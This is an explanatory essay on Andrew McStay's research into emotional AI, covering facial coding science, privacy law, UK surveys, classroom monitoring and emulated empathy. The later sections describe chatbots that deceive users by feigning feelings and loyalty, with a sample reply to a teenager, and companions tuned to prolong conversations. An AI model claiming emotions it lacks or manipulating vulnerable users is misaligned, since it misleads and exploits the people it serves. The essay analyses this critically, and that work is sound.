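# Andrew McStay on Emotional AI and the Ethics of Empathic Technologies

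## What does McStay mean by emotional AI, and what did the 2018 book argue?

Andrew McStay is Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales and director of its Emotional AI Lab. The lab studies the social, ethical and legal effects of AI that interprets human emotion or imitates empathy, using national polls, interviews, legal research and some technical work. McStay came to the subject from studying advertising and privacy, and now works closely with regulators. Bangor University's staff profile, *Andrew McStay*, lists advisory work for Ofcom (Britain's communications regulator), the Information Commissioner's Office (its data protection regulator) and Canada's privacy commissioner. It also lists a seat from 2016 to 2018 on the advisory board of Sensing Feeling, a retail project exploring emotional AI. McStay chairs a group on AI companions at the IEEE, an engineers'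 association that writes technical standards.

### Emotional AI, empathic media, automated empathy

In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) defines emotional AI as technology that senses, learns about and interacts with human emotional life. The input may be words, images, facial expressions, gaze, gestures, voice, or bodily signals such as heart rate, breathing and the electrical properties of skin. The output is a named emotional state, which someone then puts to use. The methods come from affective computing, a field that grew out of the computer scientist Rosalind Picard's work in the 1990s.

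A 2015 London billboard illustrates each step from signal to response. The advertising agency M&C Saatchi and two partners put up a digital poster for Bahio, a coffee brand that did not exist. Hidden Microsoft Kinect cameras watched the people in front of it. Software located the features and muscles of each face, tracked their movement and classified it as happy, sad or neutral. The poster then replaced whichever of its elements failed to draw positive expressions. It recorded no images of faces. In *Empathic media and advertising* (2016), McStay reports the chief innovation officer's explanation that the agency invented the brand to avoid associating its clients with "spooky" advertising.

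McStay first called such systems "empathic media", a term from a 2014 book on privacy and philosophy. McStay (2015) wrote in *The Case of Empathic Media in Advertising* that the term has "less to do with sympathy" than with technologies that can interpret people and their surroundings. It is somewhat broader than emotional AI because it also includes media such as virtual reality that let people "feel into" a place, a period or a fictional world.

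In *Automated empathy in education*, McStay uses a later term, "automated empathy", as an umbrella label for systems that identify, quantify, judge and respond to emotions, cognitive states, attention and intention. This wider label covers software that checks whether a pupil is paying attention, which raises many of the same questions even if it doesn't infer any emotion. The 2023 book *Automating Empathy* takes its title from the term and, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *New open access book* (2023), builds on the 2018 book.

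### The 2018 book: empathy as interpretation

*Emotional AI: The Rise of Empathic Media* is based mainly on more than 100 open-ended interviews of about an hour each, most of them with chief executives and others in strategic posts. The companies ranged from Facebook and IBM to student start-ups. McStay also interviewed police and security specialists, lawyers, European policymakers and privacy campaigners, ran a workshop on codes of conduct, commissioned a national survey of UK citizens, and read patent filings and product packaging. Four organisations helped write the interview questions: the Information Commissioner's Office, the advertising industry's self-regulator, the campaign group Privacy International, and M&C Saatchi, whose billboard was also a case study. Interviews like these are good evidence of what companies intended and feared, but much weaker evidence of whether the products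 worked.

The cases in *Emotional AI* extend well beyond advertising. Voice assistants were beginning to register how people speak as well as what they say, and the book has a section on Amazon's. In retail, the facial analytics firm Realeyes worked with Mothercare, a chain for expectant mothers and young children, to try to track customers' emotional states and the behaviour of shop staff. The chapter on wearables moves from devices that people choose for their own health to employers who monitor their workers' feelings.

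Smart Dubai, the emirate's smart-city programme, extends the idea to a whole population. GeoConnexion's *We want you to be happy* describes the programme's Happiness Meter, a panel of three buttons showing faces. Residents press one to rate a city service, and officials plot the results on a map. An anonymous interviewee told McStay in 2016 that Smart Dubai also used brain-sensing headsets in-house to study happiness. Unlike the buttons, a sensor doesn't require people to decide to report a feeling, and much of the book's ethics depends on that difference.

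McStay (2018) presents *Emotional AI* as largely an account of the difference between two senses of "capture", the computing sense of storing data and the sense of taking by force. McStay finds nothing innately wrong with machines that detect and respond to emotion, and expects them to improve games and other interactions with technology. McStay's condition is that people have meaningful choice and control over the capture.

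The book's boldest claim is that such machines can count as empathic, though McStay does not argue that they feel anything. McStay first separates empathy from sympathy, since a torturer may read a victim's state of mind accurately without wishing the victim well. McStay then treats empathy as "an interpretive act", in which an observer notices behaviour, places it in context, forms a judgement and responds. Machines can do a version of this with statistical patterns and rules of the form "if a person behaves like this, do that". McStay calls the result "machinic verisimilitude", meaning the appearance of intimate insight, and proposes to judge it by whether the response is appropriate. Errors do not disqualify a machine, because people misread one another too. McStay borrows a test from Picard, under which computers recognise emotion when a group of them gives "the same distribution of answers"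 as a group of humans.

This lets McStay discuss machine empathy without first settling whether machines have minds, but it also changes the standard. Picard's test measures agreement with human onlookers, so if they all mistook a polite smile for happiness, a machine that made the same mistake would pass. Judging by the response has a similar weakness, since the Bahio poster could learn which picture made people smile without understanding why.

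Manh-Tung Ho (2021), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Emotional Education*, raised two objections on this point. Ho thought its account of empathy was too narrow and recommended the psychologist Paul Bloom's distinctions between understanding a feeling, sharing it, catching it from others and caring about the person who has it. In Ho's view, current machines manage only the first. Ho also wanted much more on theories that treat emotions as products of culture and context, because the industry had built its systems on the simpler view, disputed by psychologists, that facial expressions reveal a few universal emotions. If emotions depend on context, systems that read only faces may not be able to reach "good enough" accuracy. Ho nonetheless praised the first-hand accounts of the industry and called the book a "much-needed bridge" between engineering and the humanities. The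 review is not fully independent, because it came out of a UK–Japan research project on which Ho and McStay both worked.

### Reading a crowd without identifying anyone

The privacy argument starts from how European law decides what to protect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in 2018, covers personal data, meaning information that identifies people or singles them out for different treatment. It protects biometric data more strictly, usually requiring explicit consent, but defines it as data that can confirm who a person is. *Bodily harms* (2023), a report by the digital rights group Access Now, distinguishes "hard" biometrics, which identify or verify a person, from "soft" biometrics, which sort people by traits such as age, gender or emotional state.

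Suppose a camera in a shop doorway labels each passing face happy or sad, adds one to a tally and keeps no image. Because it identifies nobody, on a straightforward reading GDPR does not apply and the shop does not need consent. In 2015 McStay put the billboard case to a senior European Commission employee who worked on digital privacy. The official replied that such a system is legal without consent if nothing it gathers can be traced back to a person. The official also agreed that GDPR, then still in draft, was not written with wide commercial use of the technique in mind, and the final text does not mention emotions.

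Not all the lawyers McStay consulted accepted this. Ashley Roughton, of the firm Nabarro, held that operators always need consent because identification is always possible. If only one person stood at the bus stop that day, the day's data concerns that person. Timothy Pitt-Payne, a barrister specialising in data protection, thought the billboard might escape this requirement because it pooled its readings. But he thought a shop system that also notes gender and reacts to each customer does single people out, even if it never learns their names. The legal gap is therefore widest for systems that only count and aggregate, and narrower for those that respond to individuals. The law firms gave their views informally and without preparation, and no court had tested the point. These views also predate the EU's AI Act of 2024, which deals with emotion recognition directly.

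Pitt-Payne also raised the harder question of why it should matter if a machine reads faces to decide whom to approach, when street fundraisers and sales staff do the same all day.

In 2016 McStay based the argument on intimacy. Information about emotion concerns something central to being a person, even when it doesn't name anyone, and a passer-by gets little in return for it, whereas online advertising at least funds content. By 2020 McStay relied mainly on dignity, arguing that a person's experience has worth in itself and that a company should not appropriate it, whether or not it knows whose experience it is. In support, McStay cites the legal scholar Orla Lynskey's point that the human right to respect for private life plainly covers an intrusive strip-search, while data protection law barely addresses one. McStay's appeal to dignity also rules out treating emotion data as mere property.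 Following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, McStay holds that "my" in "my data" does not mean what it does in "my car".

Floridi also supplies the collective side of the argument. He compares people under mass profiling to sardines because the net is cast for the shoal, and he concludes that the law must protect the shoal to save the sardine. Advertisers could treat commuters on one railway line as a group, based on its typical emotional reactions, even though no file exists on any one of them. In *New paper*, McStay sums this up as a need to think about "Our privacy" as well as "My privacy".

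Dignity explains why reading people's emotions can be wrong even when the data is anonymous. It is less useful for deciding where the wrong begins, since a salesperson also reads customers' faces without permission. McStay's best available reply is in the 2018 book, which observes that machines record, remember and detect physiological detail that human senses cannot. But a poster that stores no faces and sorts expressions into three categories does little of this, so the objection is weakest against the system that prompted it. McStay's legal remedy is also awkward. He pointed to Article 9(4) of GDPR, which lets member states add conditions on the use of biometric data, but GDPR uses that term only for data that identifies people, so the article seems not to cover anonymous readings.

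### Public opinion and the "unusual consensus"

Both *Big Data & Society* papers draw on one online survey, which the polling company ICM Unlimited carried out in November 2015 with 2,068 people across Great Britain. It asked about five uses of emotion detection: social media images, billboards, games, films that change their plot, and voice search. The 2016 paper reports only the answers about billboards. Half of respondents were "not OK" with the practice, 33% accepted it if the data was anonymous, 8% accepted a link to their identity, and 9% did not know. The 2020 paper averages the answers to all five questions and reports that age was the only characteristic that made a marked difference.

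| Average across five uses | All | Aged 18–24 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not OK | 50.6% | 31.4% | 66.3% |
| OK if anonymous | 30.7% | 43.1% | 24.0% |
| OK if linked to identity | 8.3% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Don't know | 10.4% | 11.8% | 8.0% |

The 2020 figures come from the same people on the same occasion as the 2016 figures, so they do not confirm the earlier results. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about two points, which makes "half" of citizens a safer description than McStay's "over half". Respondents had no explanation of the technology beyond the question itself. The firmest result is that few people in any age group were willing to have emotional data tied to their identity. McStay's suggestion that opposition will fade as the young grow older is less well supported, because one survey cannot show whether people keep their attitudes or become warier with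 age.

The "unusual consensus" in the 2020 paper's title is among professionals more than the public. By 2017 McStay had completed 108 interviews, of which 33 dealt with emotional AI that does not identify people: 21 with people in industry, six with privacy groups, and six with lawyers, policymakers and self-regulators. McStay had expected conflict, but companies working with voice, face and body data said they favoured opt-in consent, and the privacy groups did not reject the technology outright. Gus Hosein of Privacy International, speaking personally, said that even anonymous detection "is still taking something from me", yet he saw benefits if people had control and a say over outcomes. A London workshop in September 2016 had a similar result. Its 21 participants, nearly half of them from technology companies, agreed that nobody should collect emotional data covertly and that users'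 benefit should come before commercial gain.

Advertisers and retailers were mostly not part of the agreement. Rory Sutherland of the agency Ogilvy & Mather called anonymous emotional analytics in public places "absolutely gorgeous". The over-55s were not part of it for the opposite reason, since most of them wanted no emotion detection at all. McStay counts younger people as possible members because they were open to anonymous uses.

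McStay calls the consensus weak because its members had different motives. Campaigners cared about manipulation and consent, while companies feared that their clients would avoid anything creepy. That fear would fade as the technology became familiar, and the interviewees who worked with bodily data all expected the technology to become ubiquitous, some within five years. These forecasts were about the narrow, single-purpose systems of the 2010s. Trials in public places followed. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-powered emotional surveillance can threaten personal autonomy and democracy* describes one at London Underground stations, whose aims included preventing crime, measuring satisfaction and attracting advertisers.

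In 2016 McStay recommended voluntary codes and watching and waiting, because he thought European regulators would not soon rewrite the basic principles of data protection. The 2020 paper called for regulation while the consensus lasted. But the interviewees were divided on regulation. Several companies complained that the rules were unclear, but none asked for new legislation. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, wanted better regulation by centralised institutions. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American counterpart, was wary of more government regulation because technology moves faster than law, but he still thought companies should be legally required to tell users how they process their data.

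## Can machines read emotions, and when does McStay think they should try?

Most commercial systems that read faces use facial coding, the technique behind the Bahio poster. The software tracks landmarks such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, and matches their movement to a short list of emotions. McStay notes that Microsoft's Azure service used eight labels: happiness, sadness, neutral, anger, contempt, disgust, surprise and fear. The results can look very precise. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026).

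Computer vision can detect that the corners of a mouth have risen, but concluding that the person is happy requires a theory of emotion. Companies mostly took theirs from the psychologist Paul Ekman. Marda and Jakubowska, campaigners who want a ban on emotion recognition, summarise his theory of basic emotions as three claims: outward expressions reliably reveal inner emotions, feelings briefly "leak" onto the face in micro-expressions, and people display feelings in the same way in every culture.

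McStay thinks companies chose this theory because it was convenient. Matching facial movements to fixed labels is easy to program, and a universal theory lets a company sell one product everywhere. Microsoft researchers published work on the theory's limits in 2018, yet the company went on using it for years. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire emotion inference from its Azure Face services. McStay points out that the company promised only to "carefully analyze" its other systems that infer emotion, not to stop all such work.

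### How much a face reveals

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has led the scientific case against this approach. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether observers can infer emotion from facial movements. Marda and Jakubowska say the review covered more than a thousand papers and found no reliable relationship between expressions and inner states. To detect anger from scowls, a machine needs people to scowl consistently when they are angry (reliability) and only when they are angry (specificity), but people may be angry without scowling and may scowl when they are concentrating.

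*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* tested universality by asking Hadza participants in Tanzania and American participants to label six facial configurations in their own words. The Americans gave the expected label about equally consistently for all six. The Hadza did no better than chance on four. They did best on the scowl, which 65% (28 people) labelled as anger, compared with the 16% expected by chance. But anger was also their most characteristic label for the wrinkled nose, which Ekman's theory assigns to disgust. Because the experiment tested how people label faces, it can't show which faces the Hadza make when they are angry.

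In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues studied how people produce expressions, using photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. Volunteers rated how far each scenario evoked 13 categories of emotion. Three experts then coded the 604 photographs with the Facial Action Coding System, in which each "action unit" represents the movement of one or more facial muscles, according to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*. Barrett reasoned that if a scowl were the expression of anger, actors should scowl for anger and for nothing else, but their faces varied. The actors were performing, though one might expect performers to exaggerate a stereotype if it existed.

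Le Mau and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.31 between the predicted faces and measures of the matching emotions, where 1 would be a perfect match. People made the predicted face in roughly one emotional episode in five. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) looked separately at studies that measured full expressions and found an average effect of only 0.13.

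Some researchers don't think these numbers refute Ekman. Their published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols's data show a substantial association, as large as one and a half times the average effect in social psychology. This is a fair defence of the claim that faces carry some information about emotion, but it gives much less support to the products. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation, which may interest a psychologist comparing groups but is a poor basis for telling a teacher that a particular child is bored.

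Part of the difficulty may be that facial expressions don't always show emotion. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, many faces that observers take for emotions are social signals. An "angry" face may convey condemnation, and a "happy" one approval. If so, their meaning depends on who is looking and what has just happened. Barrett puts context at the centre of the dispute in *Context Reconsidered* (2022) and again in Northeastern's article of November 2026. The article covers why machine learning has not settled a century-old argument over how to classify emotions, and what tidy categories leave out.

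### The physiognomic critique and the 2023 book

Some critics go further and link emotion recognition to physiognomy, which the US National Library of Medicine describes as the practice of assessing mental character from facial features and other physical characteristics, now a debunked pseudoscience. In 2018, researchers at the AI Now Institute warned that physiognomic ideas were re-emerging in emotion recognition. One of them, Kate Crawford, is quoted in The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018) calling a Shanghai study that claimed to detect criminality from faces "literal phrenology".

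The comparison is not exact, because a criminality detector draws conclusions from the fixed shape of a face, while facial coding follows its movement, which belongs to a related tradition called pathognomy. Real Life's *Lying Eyes* credits Charles Darwin's 1872 book on emotional expression with turning scientific discussion from shape towards movement. Movement is better evidence because a smile, unlike a jawline, changes with circumstances. The critique is strongest where a system treats movement as evidence of a fixed trait, as when an employer judges character from a few minutes of expression. It also has force where the labels vary with race. McStay cites a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, which found that systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ gave Black people disproportionately negative labels, notably anger, especially when an expression was ambiguous.

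In *Automating Empathy* (2023), McStay traces empathic technologies back to physiognomy and pathognomy and devotes a chapter to the critique, much of which he accepts. He calls the belief that reading a body lets one "feel into" another person "epistemologically problematic", meaning that it is an unsound route to knowledge. This is a harsher view than he took in his 2018 book, where a machine could count as empathic if it responded appropriately. But he does not rest his case on bad science. In a 2022 essay on schools, he wrote that pseudoscience "is not the core problem", because a company can answer the charge by collecting more data.

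Another chapter concerns "hyperreal emotion". The philosopher Jean Baudrillard used "hyperreal" for a representation that replaces what it once represented. Facial coding can be described this way. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary set the doors of its Beijing office to open when people grinned. The system treats a grin as happiness, so staff who want to get in will grin whatever they feel. *Labels and Emotions* makes a similar historical argument that machine learning changes the psychological categories engineers build into it. If so, a system may become more "accurate" partly because people learn to act out its labels.

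In his approach, hybrid ethics, McStay starts from the premise that people are already entangled with new technologies. He draws on several philosophical traditions to judge which kinds of entanglement are good for people, individually and together. This suits technologies that people already live with, such as cars that monitor drivers for fatigue, but is less convincing for technologies that have yet to arrive. McStay wrote in 2022 that Intel's engagement monitoring was not yet in UK classrooms. A school that has never installed such cameras can still decline them.

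One of those traditions is Japanese. McStay draws on philosophers including Nishida Kitarō and Watsuji Tetsurō, who engaged closely with Western thought, for their emphasis on community, wholeness, sincerity and heart. He contrasts this with Western debates about AI that begin with the individual. The emphasis on community supports his older claim that a group can have a privacy interest even when a system identifies none of its members. The emphasis on wholeness also supports Barrett's point, because it counts against treating an emotion as something a camera can separate from a person's situation. McStay does not present Japanese practice as a model, and thinks Japan could make better use of its own ethical thought. These ideas also do not settle particular cases, since an employer could invoke community to justify monitoring its staff for the sake of group harmony.

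### Would greater accuracy help?

Barrett's objection that a face means little without context seems to suggest that companies could fix the problem by adding context. In *Hello Automated Empathy* (2021), an article for Technology and Society, McStay writes that this would require data on a person's history and physiology, where they are, who they are with and what they are doing. He accepts that the extra data would improve accuracy. It would not remove cultural differences, and he mentions the Japanese workplace analytics firm Empath, which counts sorrow as a basic emotion.

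Greater accuracy would require more surveillance. A crude poster that mistakes politeness for delight reveals very little about anyone. A system that could tell the two apart would need a good deal of information about the person smiling, and McStay warns in his 2022 essay that the pseudoscience critique therefore "invites more profiling". Accuracy would still fix some harms, such as a pupil being wrongly marked as inattentive. But it would make others worse, because correctly reading a feeling that someone meant to keep private is a greater intrusion than misreading it.

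Marda and Jakubowska reject the promise of accuracy, arguing that these systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do". The research supports them about systems that read only faces. If the same scowl accompanies several emotional states, no amount of training on scowls will separate them. The research does not show that a system with access to speech, history and circumstances must fail, and McStay's position has the advantage of not depending on that prediction. Marda and Jakubowska's second argument, which is closer to McStay's, is that emotion recognition would violate dignity and require constant surveillance even if the science were sound.

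### A classroom and a game

These objections combine in schools, as McStay sets out in *Automated empathy in education* (Digital Futures Commission, *Education Data Futures Essay 17*, 2022). Intel's education branch was researching a classroom computer that would predict pupils' engagement during a lesson by following their faces, heads and upper bodies with cameras, recording how they used the keyboard and mouse, and timing how long they took over tasks. Intel also worked with Classroom Technologies on Class, software that runs on top of Zoom and, its makers claim, detects whether students are bored, distracted or confused.

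The software's claimed benefit is that it can closely watch and record every child in a large class, which a teacher can't do. It might also help to personalise lessons. These are reasonable aims, but the validity problem is worse here than with adults. McStay cites Barrett and colleagues' observation that facial coding is especially poor with children, who are still learning how to express emotion. Even a correct reading might not help much. If a class loses interest, the teacher still doesn't know whether the material or the delivery was dull, or what to change.

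McStay discusses emotion monitoring in Chinese classrooms, drawing on a 2021 report by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19. The report describes Hanwang Education's Class Care System, where students feigned interest and gamed the system for rewards. More generally, ARTICLE 19 found that emotion monitoring in Chinese classrooms was popular with neither students nor teachers. Feigning damages the data, because the camera then measures how well students can look interested. It also harms the students, who learn to perform for the camera throughout the day.

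Consent does little to solve this problem, because children have to attend school and a pupil who objects to a camera usually cannot choose another classroom. Vendors may argue that nobody needs to consent if they report only the overall attention of the class, but McStay replies that groups can hold privacy rights too. He also points out that EU and UK law sets no minimum lifespan for personal data, so data may count as personal even if it lasts only a fraction of a second before the software pools it.

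The power relations extend beyond the classroom, since a company can use children's expressions to train software that it later sells for testing advertisements. A school can also use the scores for purposes that nobody mentioned at the start, and teachers may be assessed too. McStay's lab raised such harms with the United Nations committee on children's rights, whose 2021 guidance treats emotion analytics as an interference with children's privacy and freedom of thought. He is unusually firm about schools. Even with better methods, he calls the technology "incommensurable with current and near future social values", because children need some mental and emotional reserve to flourish.

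McStay sees "a lot of promise" in a game that uses biometric input to improve play and processes all of it on the player's own device. The player chooses the game, benefits from it and can stop. A mistaken reading might make a level too easy. No teacher or employer sees the result, and the company doesn't gain a database of players' feelings. The game may help explain the conclusion of *Automating Empathy* that automated empathy "needs to be inverted" to function ethically, so that the system works for the person it senses.

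However, local processing only controls where the data goes. A game could detect a player's frustration and immediately offer to sell a way past the level, without ever sending a reading off the device. This would keep the player's privacy intact but still exploit a weakness.

### What people fear about manipulation

In *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer et al., 2024), McStay and four colleagues studied this worry among UK adults. They define manipulation as undermining someone's freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. In 2021 they ran ten online focus groups with 46 people: 12 younger adults, 13 people over 65, 10 who identified as disabled and 11 from ethnic minorities. Participants followed a fictional story through everyday encounters with emotion profiling. They made a choice in each encounter and usually saw both a good and a bad outcome.

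Manipulation came up in two of the settings. One was a social media feed with a deepfake of the broadcaster David Attenborough and some dancing polar bears. The other was a toy dinosaur that reacted to a child's voice and face. People liked the fun and the convenience, but Ron, from an older group, suspected that the toy would notice a child struggling to read and then push a product to match. From the discussions, the researchers distinguished manipulation that covertly exploits people's weaknesses from manipulation that damages their capacity for rational thought. Participants raised the second kind only when discussing social media.

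A survey of 2,068 UK adults followed in the summer of 2022. It covered ten uses of emotional AI, with questions on manipulation for two of them.

| Response | All | Aged 18–24 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with deepfakes and bots promoting causes | 19% | 29% | 5% |
| Concerned about telling what is real | 72% | 63% | 84% |
| Concerned about telling what is popular | 73% | 64% | 90% |
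| Comfortable with emotion-sensing toys | 38% | 44% | 31% |
| Concerned about what the toy tells the child | 63% | 68% | 68% |
| Concerned about where the toy's data goes | 68% | 67% | 79% |

Younger adults were more relaxed about deepfakes, as they had been about emotion detection in McStay's 2015 survey. But the youngest and oldest groups agreed exactly about what a toy might tell a child, which is some evidence that not all opposition will fade as younger generations replace older ones.

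The survey is better evidence about toys than about emotion profiling online. Its social media question concerned deepfakes and bots, which can work without reading anyone's emotions. The question also used a loaded term for them, "digital manipulation tools". The results measure people's fear of manipulation rather than whether it happens, as Bakir and colleagues acknowledge. They found few studies of manipulation through biometric systems, and mixed evidence on social media. In research with Meta around the 2020 US election, changing people's feeds for three months greatly affected their behaviour online but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Bakir and colleagues still want regulators to put precaution ahead of innovation where profiling covertly exploits vulnerabilities.

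### "It depends", or a ban?

Asked in 2021 whether emotion recognition is acceptable, McStay answered that "it depends". Marda, of ARTICLE 19, and Jakubowska, of the digital rights network EDRi, disagree that it depends. They wrote while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The draft treated most emotion recognition systems as low or minimal risk and required little more than telling people about them. Their examples involve public authorities. From 2007, American airport officers looked for deception and stress in travellers' behaviour and expressions. Government auditors questioned the method and called for cuts to its funding. The EU's iBorderCtrl project experimented with software that looked for deception in migrants' faces. People screened this way can't disprove what the system reports about them, and the official who relies on the report also decides their case.

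The answer "it depends" leaves open who decides. This is a serious problem, because a border agency or an employer will usually find that its own circumstances justify using emotional AI. McStay's reasoning about schools suggests that he sees the danger, since he comes close to supporting a ban there. The EU reached a similar result for workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

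The remaining disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Marda and Jakubowska exclude from their ban devices that infer only a physical state, such as a heart monitor that warns of a heart attack. Their ban would arguably also allow a game that becomes harder as the player's pulse slows, provided its maker never claims that it can tell what the player feels. They disagree with McStay about games whose makers do claim this, when the player is willing and the device is private. Banning those games would protect adults from a fairly small risk that they had chosen to take. The case for banning such toys is much stronger, because the player is a child and the seller may profit from the reading.

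Tutoring software is developers' best reply. By the 2010s Sidney D'Mello's Affective AutoTutor was using facial coding, body movement and patterns of interaction to detect boredom, confusion and frustration, and it responded with encouragement. Such a tutor can be useful without being right every time, because a wrong reading only gives the student an unnecessary hint. If it kept its readings on the student's device and shared them with nobody, McStay's objections about commercial reuse and self-surveillance would be much weaker, but his question about whether the technology is necessary would remain. A tutor can detect a good deal of confusion from wrong answers and slow responses, so its developer would have to show that a camera adds enough to justify filming a child.

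## What changes when AI appears to care?

People usually tell a chatbot how they feel, so the weak link between expressions and emotions matters less than it does for a camera that infers feelings from faces. The ethical difficulty is instead that the chatbot's reply may suggest that the system cares about the person. McStay has studied this problem since 2022, when he published a paper on the companion app Replika, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *Companions*. His usual co-author on the subject is Vian Bakir, a professor of political communication and journalism at Bangor.

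Companies are combining the older technology with the new. In a post for the research programme Responsible AI UK, McStay and Bakir discuss a collaboration between Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Hume, which infers emotion from outward signals. A combined system could use what people say to correct the emotions it infers from how they say it. It could also obtain the context that facial coding lacks, since companion users volunteer their history, their worries and the names of the people who upset them. McStay had warned that better accuracy would require more profiling, and these users supply much of the information for it themselves.

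### Weak, strong and emulated empathy

Bakir and McStay (2024), in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, distinguish weak from strong empathy. Weak empathy means sensing, profiling or judging people's states and behaviour, and interacting with them on that basis. Strong empathy adds fellow-feeling, solidarity, a sense of being present with the other person, and responsibility towards them. Emulated empathy is the use of AI to simulate strong empathy when the system is capable only of weak empathy.

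Suppose a 15-year-old girl types that her best friend has stopped speaking to her and that she ate lunch alone. A chatbot might reply, "That sounds lonely. Did something happen between you, or did it come out of nowhere?" Weak empathy is enough to produce this reply, which names a likely feeling and asks a sensible question. Another chatbot might reply, "My heart aches for you. I've been thinking about you all day, and I'll never leave you like she did." This reply claims to feel for her, claims to have thought about her all day, and promises loyalty. On McStay's account, the system can offer none of these. It also can't keep its promise to stay, because the company may change or withdraw the chatbot.

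Ordinary replies are harder to classify, since some readers will take even "that sounds lonely" as sympathy. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) treats emulated empathy as a design property of any general assistant "tuned to sound warm", not just companion apps. Emulated empathy also does not require a plan to deceive. Language models learn from conversations in which people comfort one another, and the Emotional AI Lab notes that chatbots sometimes emulate empathy as a by-product of how developers build them.

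McStay now uses "weak empathy" for what his 2018 book counted as machine empathy. The summary of the 2024 white paper uses "emulated" and "weak" empathy as synonyms, but its main text separates them. Separating them is more useful, because a system can respond to someone's mood without pretending to share it.

### What the distinction assumes about machines

McStay assumes that today's systems feel nothing. He and Bakir acknowledge that some people think brains and computers may be functionally equivalent, but leave that debate "for a future day". In *Emulated Empathy*, McStay (2025) concedes that AI systems may arguably have "functional aspects of empathy", but maintains that human and computational empathy differ fundamentally.

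A functionalist would press him on that concession. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, regardless of what the thing that has it is made of. On this view, fellow-feeling is a state that another person's distress causes and that changes what one notices, wants and does. A machine with a state that played this role would have fellow-feeling, and McStay could not exclude it merely by defining strong empathy as human. But the functionalist need not believe the second chatbot, because kind sentences are only one effect of empathy. A system that produced them while nothing else in its behaviour changed would fail the functional test too.

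O'Driscoll and Dechant argue in *Processed Empathy* that meaningful connection comes from the shared vulnerability of mortal beings. If so, no chatbot could care about anyone, however it behaved. Their argument would give McStay's distinction a firmer basis, but only for people who already accept that caring requires being alive.

His practical argument does not depend on either theory. If a chatbot did no processing about the girl between her messages, it was not thinking about her all day, even if machines may one day have feelings. A company with no evidence that its product has feelings has no good grounds for letting the product claim to have them.

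### Is the deception always wrong?

Bakir and McStay wrote the white paper to inform IEEE 7014.1, the standard on emulated empathy that McStay's IEEE group was drafting. They wanted to get beyond "simplistic critiques" of deception, so they began with lies between people. Plato allowed rulers to lie for the public good, while Kant rejected all lies because contracts and laws depend on truthfulness. Most utilitarians disapprove of lying because it damages trust, but accept it where the overall results are better. People also tolerate white lies, and theatre audiences consent to an illusion.

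Bakir and McStay borrow two terms for deception by machines from the philosopher John Danaher. In "superficial state deception", a signal suggests a capacity or feeling that the machine lacks, as when engineers program a robot to look sad while it delivers bad news. In "hidden state deception", a signal conceals something the machine has, as when a robot turns its head away while its sensors keep recording. Bakir and McStay class emulated empathy as superficial state deception. A companion could deceive in both ways if its warmth also hid that its maker had tuned it to prolong conversations.

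Several philosophers condemn such displays. Robert Sparrow thinks that an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is. Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that one-way relationships with machines threaten the habit of mutual care across society. Mlonyeni objects to companions that learn to mirror their users, because people may mistake the mirroring for independent agreement. This "emotional bubble" would leave them unprepared for anyone who feels differently. Mark Coeckelbergh, by contrast, compares these technologies to a magic show, which the magician and the spectators create together. He would judge the quality and consequences of the performance instead of calling it deception.

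Bakir and McStay conclude that deception in emulated empathy is not always bad. They accept it when it helps an interaction that serves the user, or entertains people who know what they are dealing with. Siri's "uh-huh" is harmless, for example, and the robotic seal Paro may help older people in care. They object to deception that exploits people, undermines their autonomy or leads them to mistake weak empathy for strong. The duty of honesty is stronger when a companion takes on a role in which people expect loyalty. They urge caution with children, and prohibition in some circumstances.

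Much of this depends on consent, which is less certain with an AI companion than in a theatre. A theatregoer leaves after two hours, while a companion's user may come back every day for a year. Bakir and McStay observe that people mostly perceive humanlike qualities involuntarily, and that loneliness may make them more prone to do so. The people who most want a companion may therefore find it hardest to treat it as a performance.

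Two parts of their advice also conflict. They recommend that a system should not feign mental states, which would rule out the second reply to the girl, but they let designers balance honesty against users' enjoyment if there are no real-world consequences and no risk of confusion. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* is stricter. It argues that a companion can give support without claiming to share the feeling, and that disclosure is not enough because most people already know they are not talking to a human. Bakir and McStay's exception is reasonable for adults who have chosen interactive fiction, since characters in novels claim feelings too. An app that comforts children would lose very little by following the stricter rule, because the first reply to the girl was already kind.

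### Character.ai

Character.ai lets people talk by text or voice with characters that they or other users have created. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first civil lawsuit against the company, in Florida, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide.

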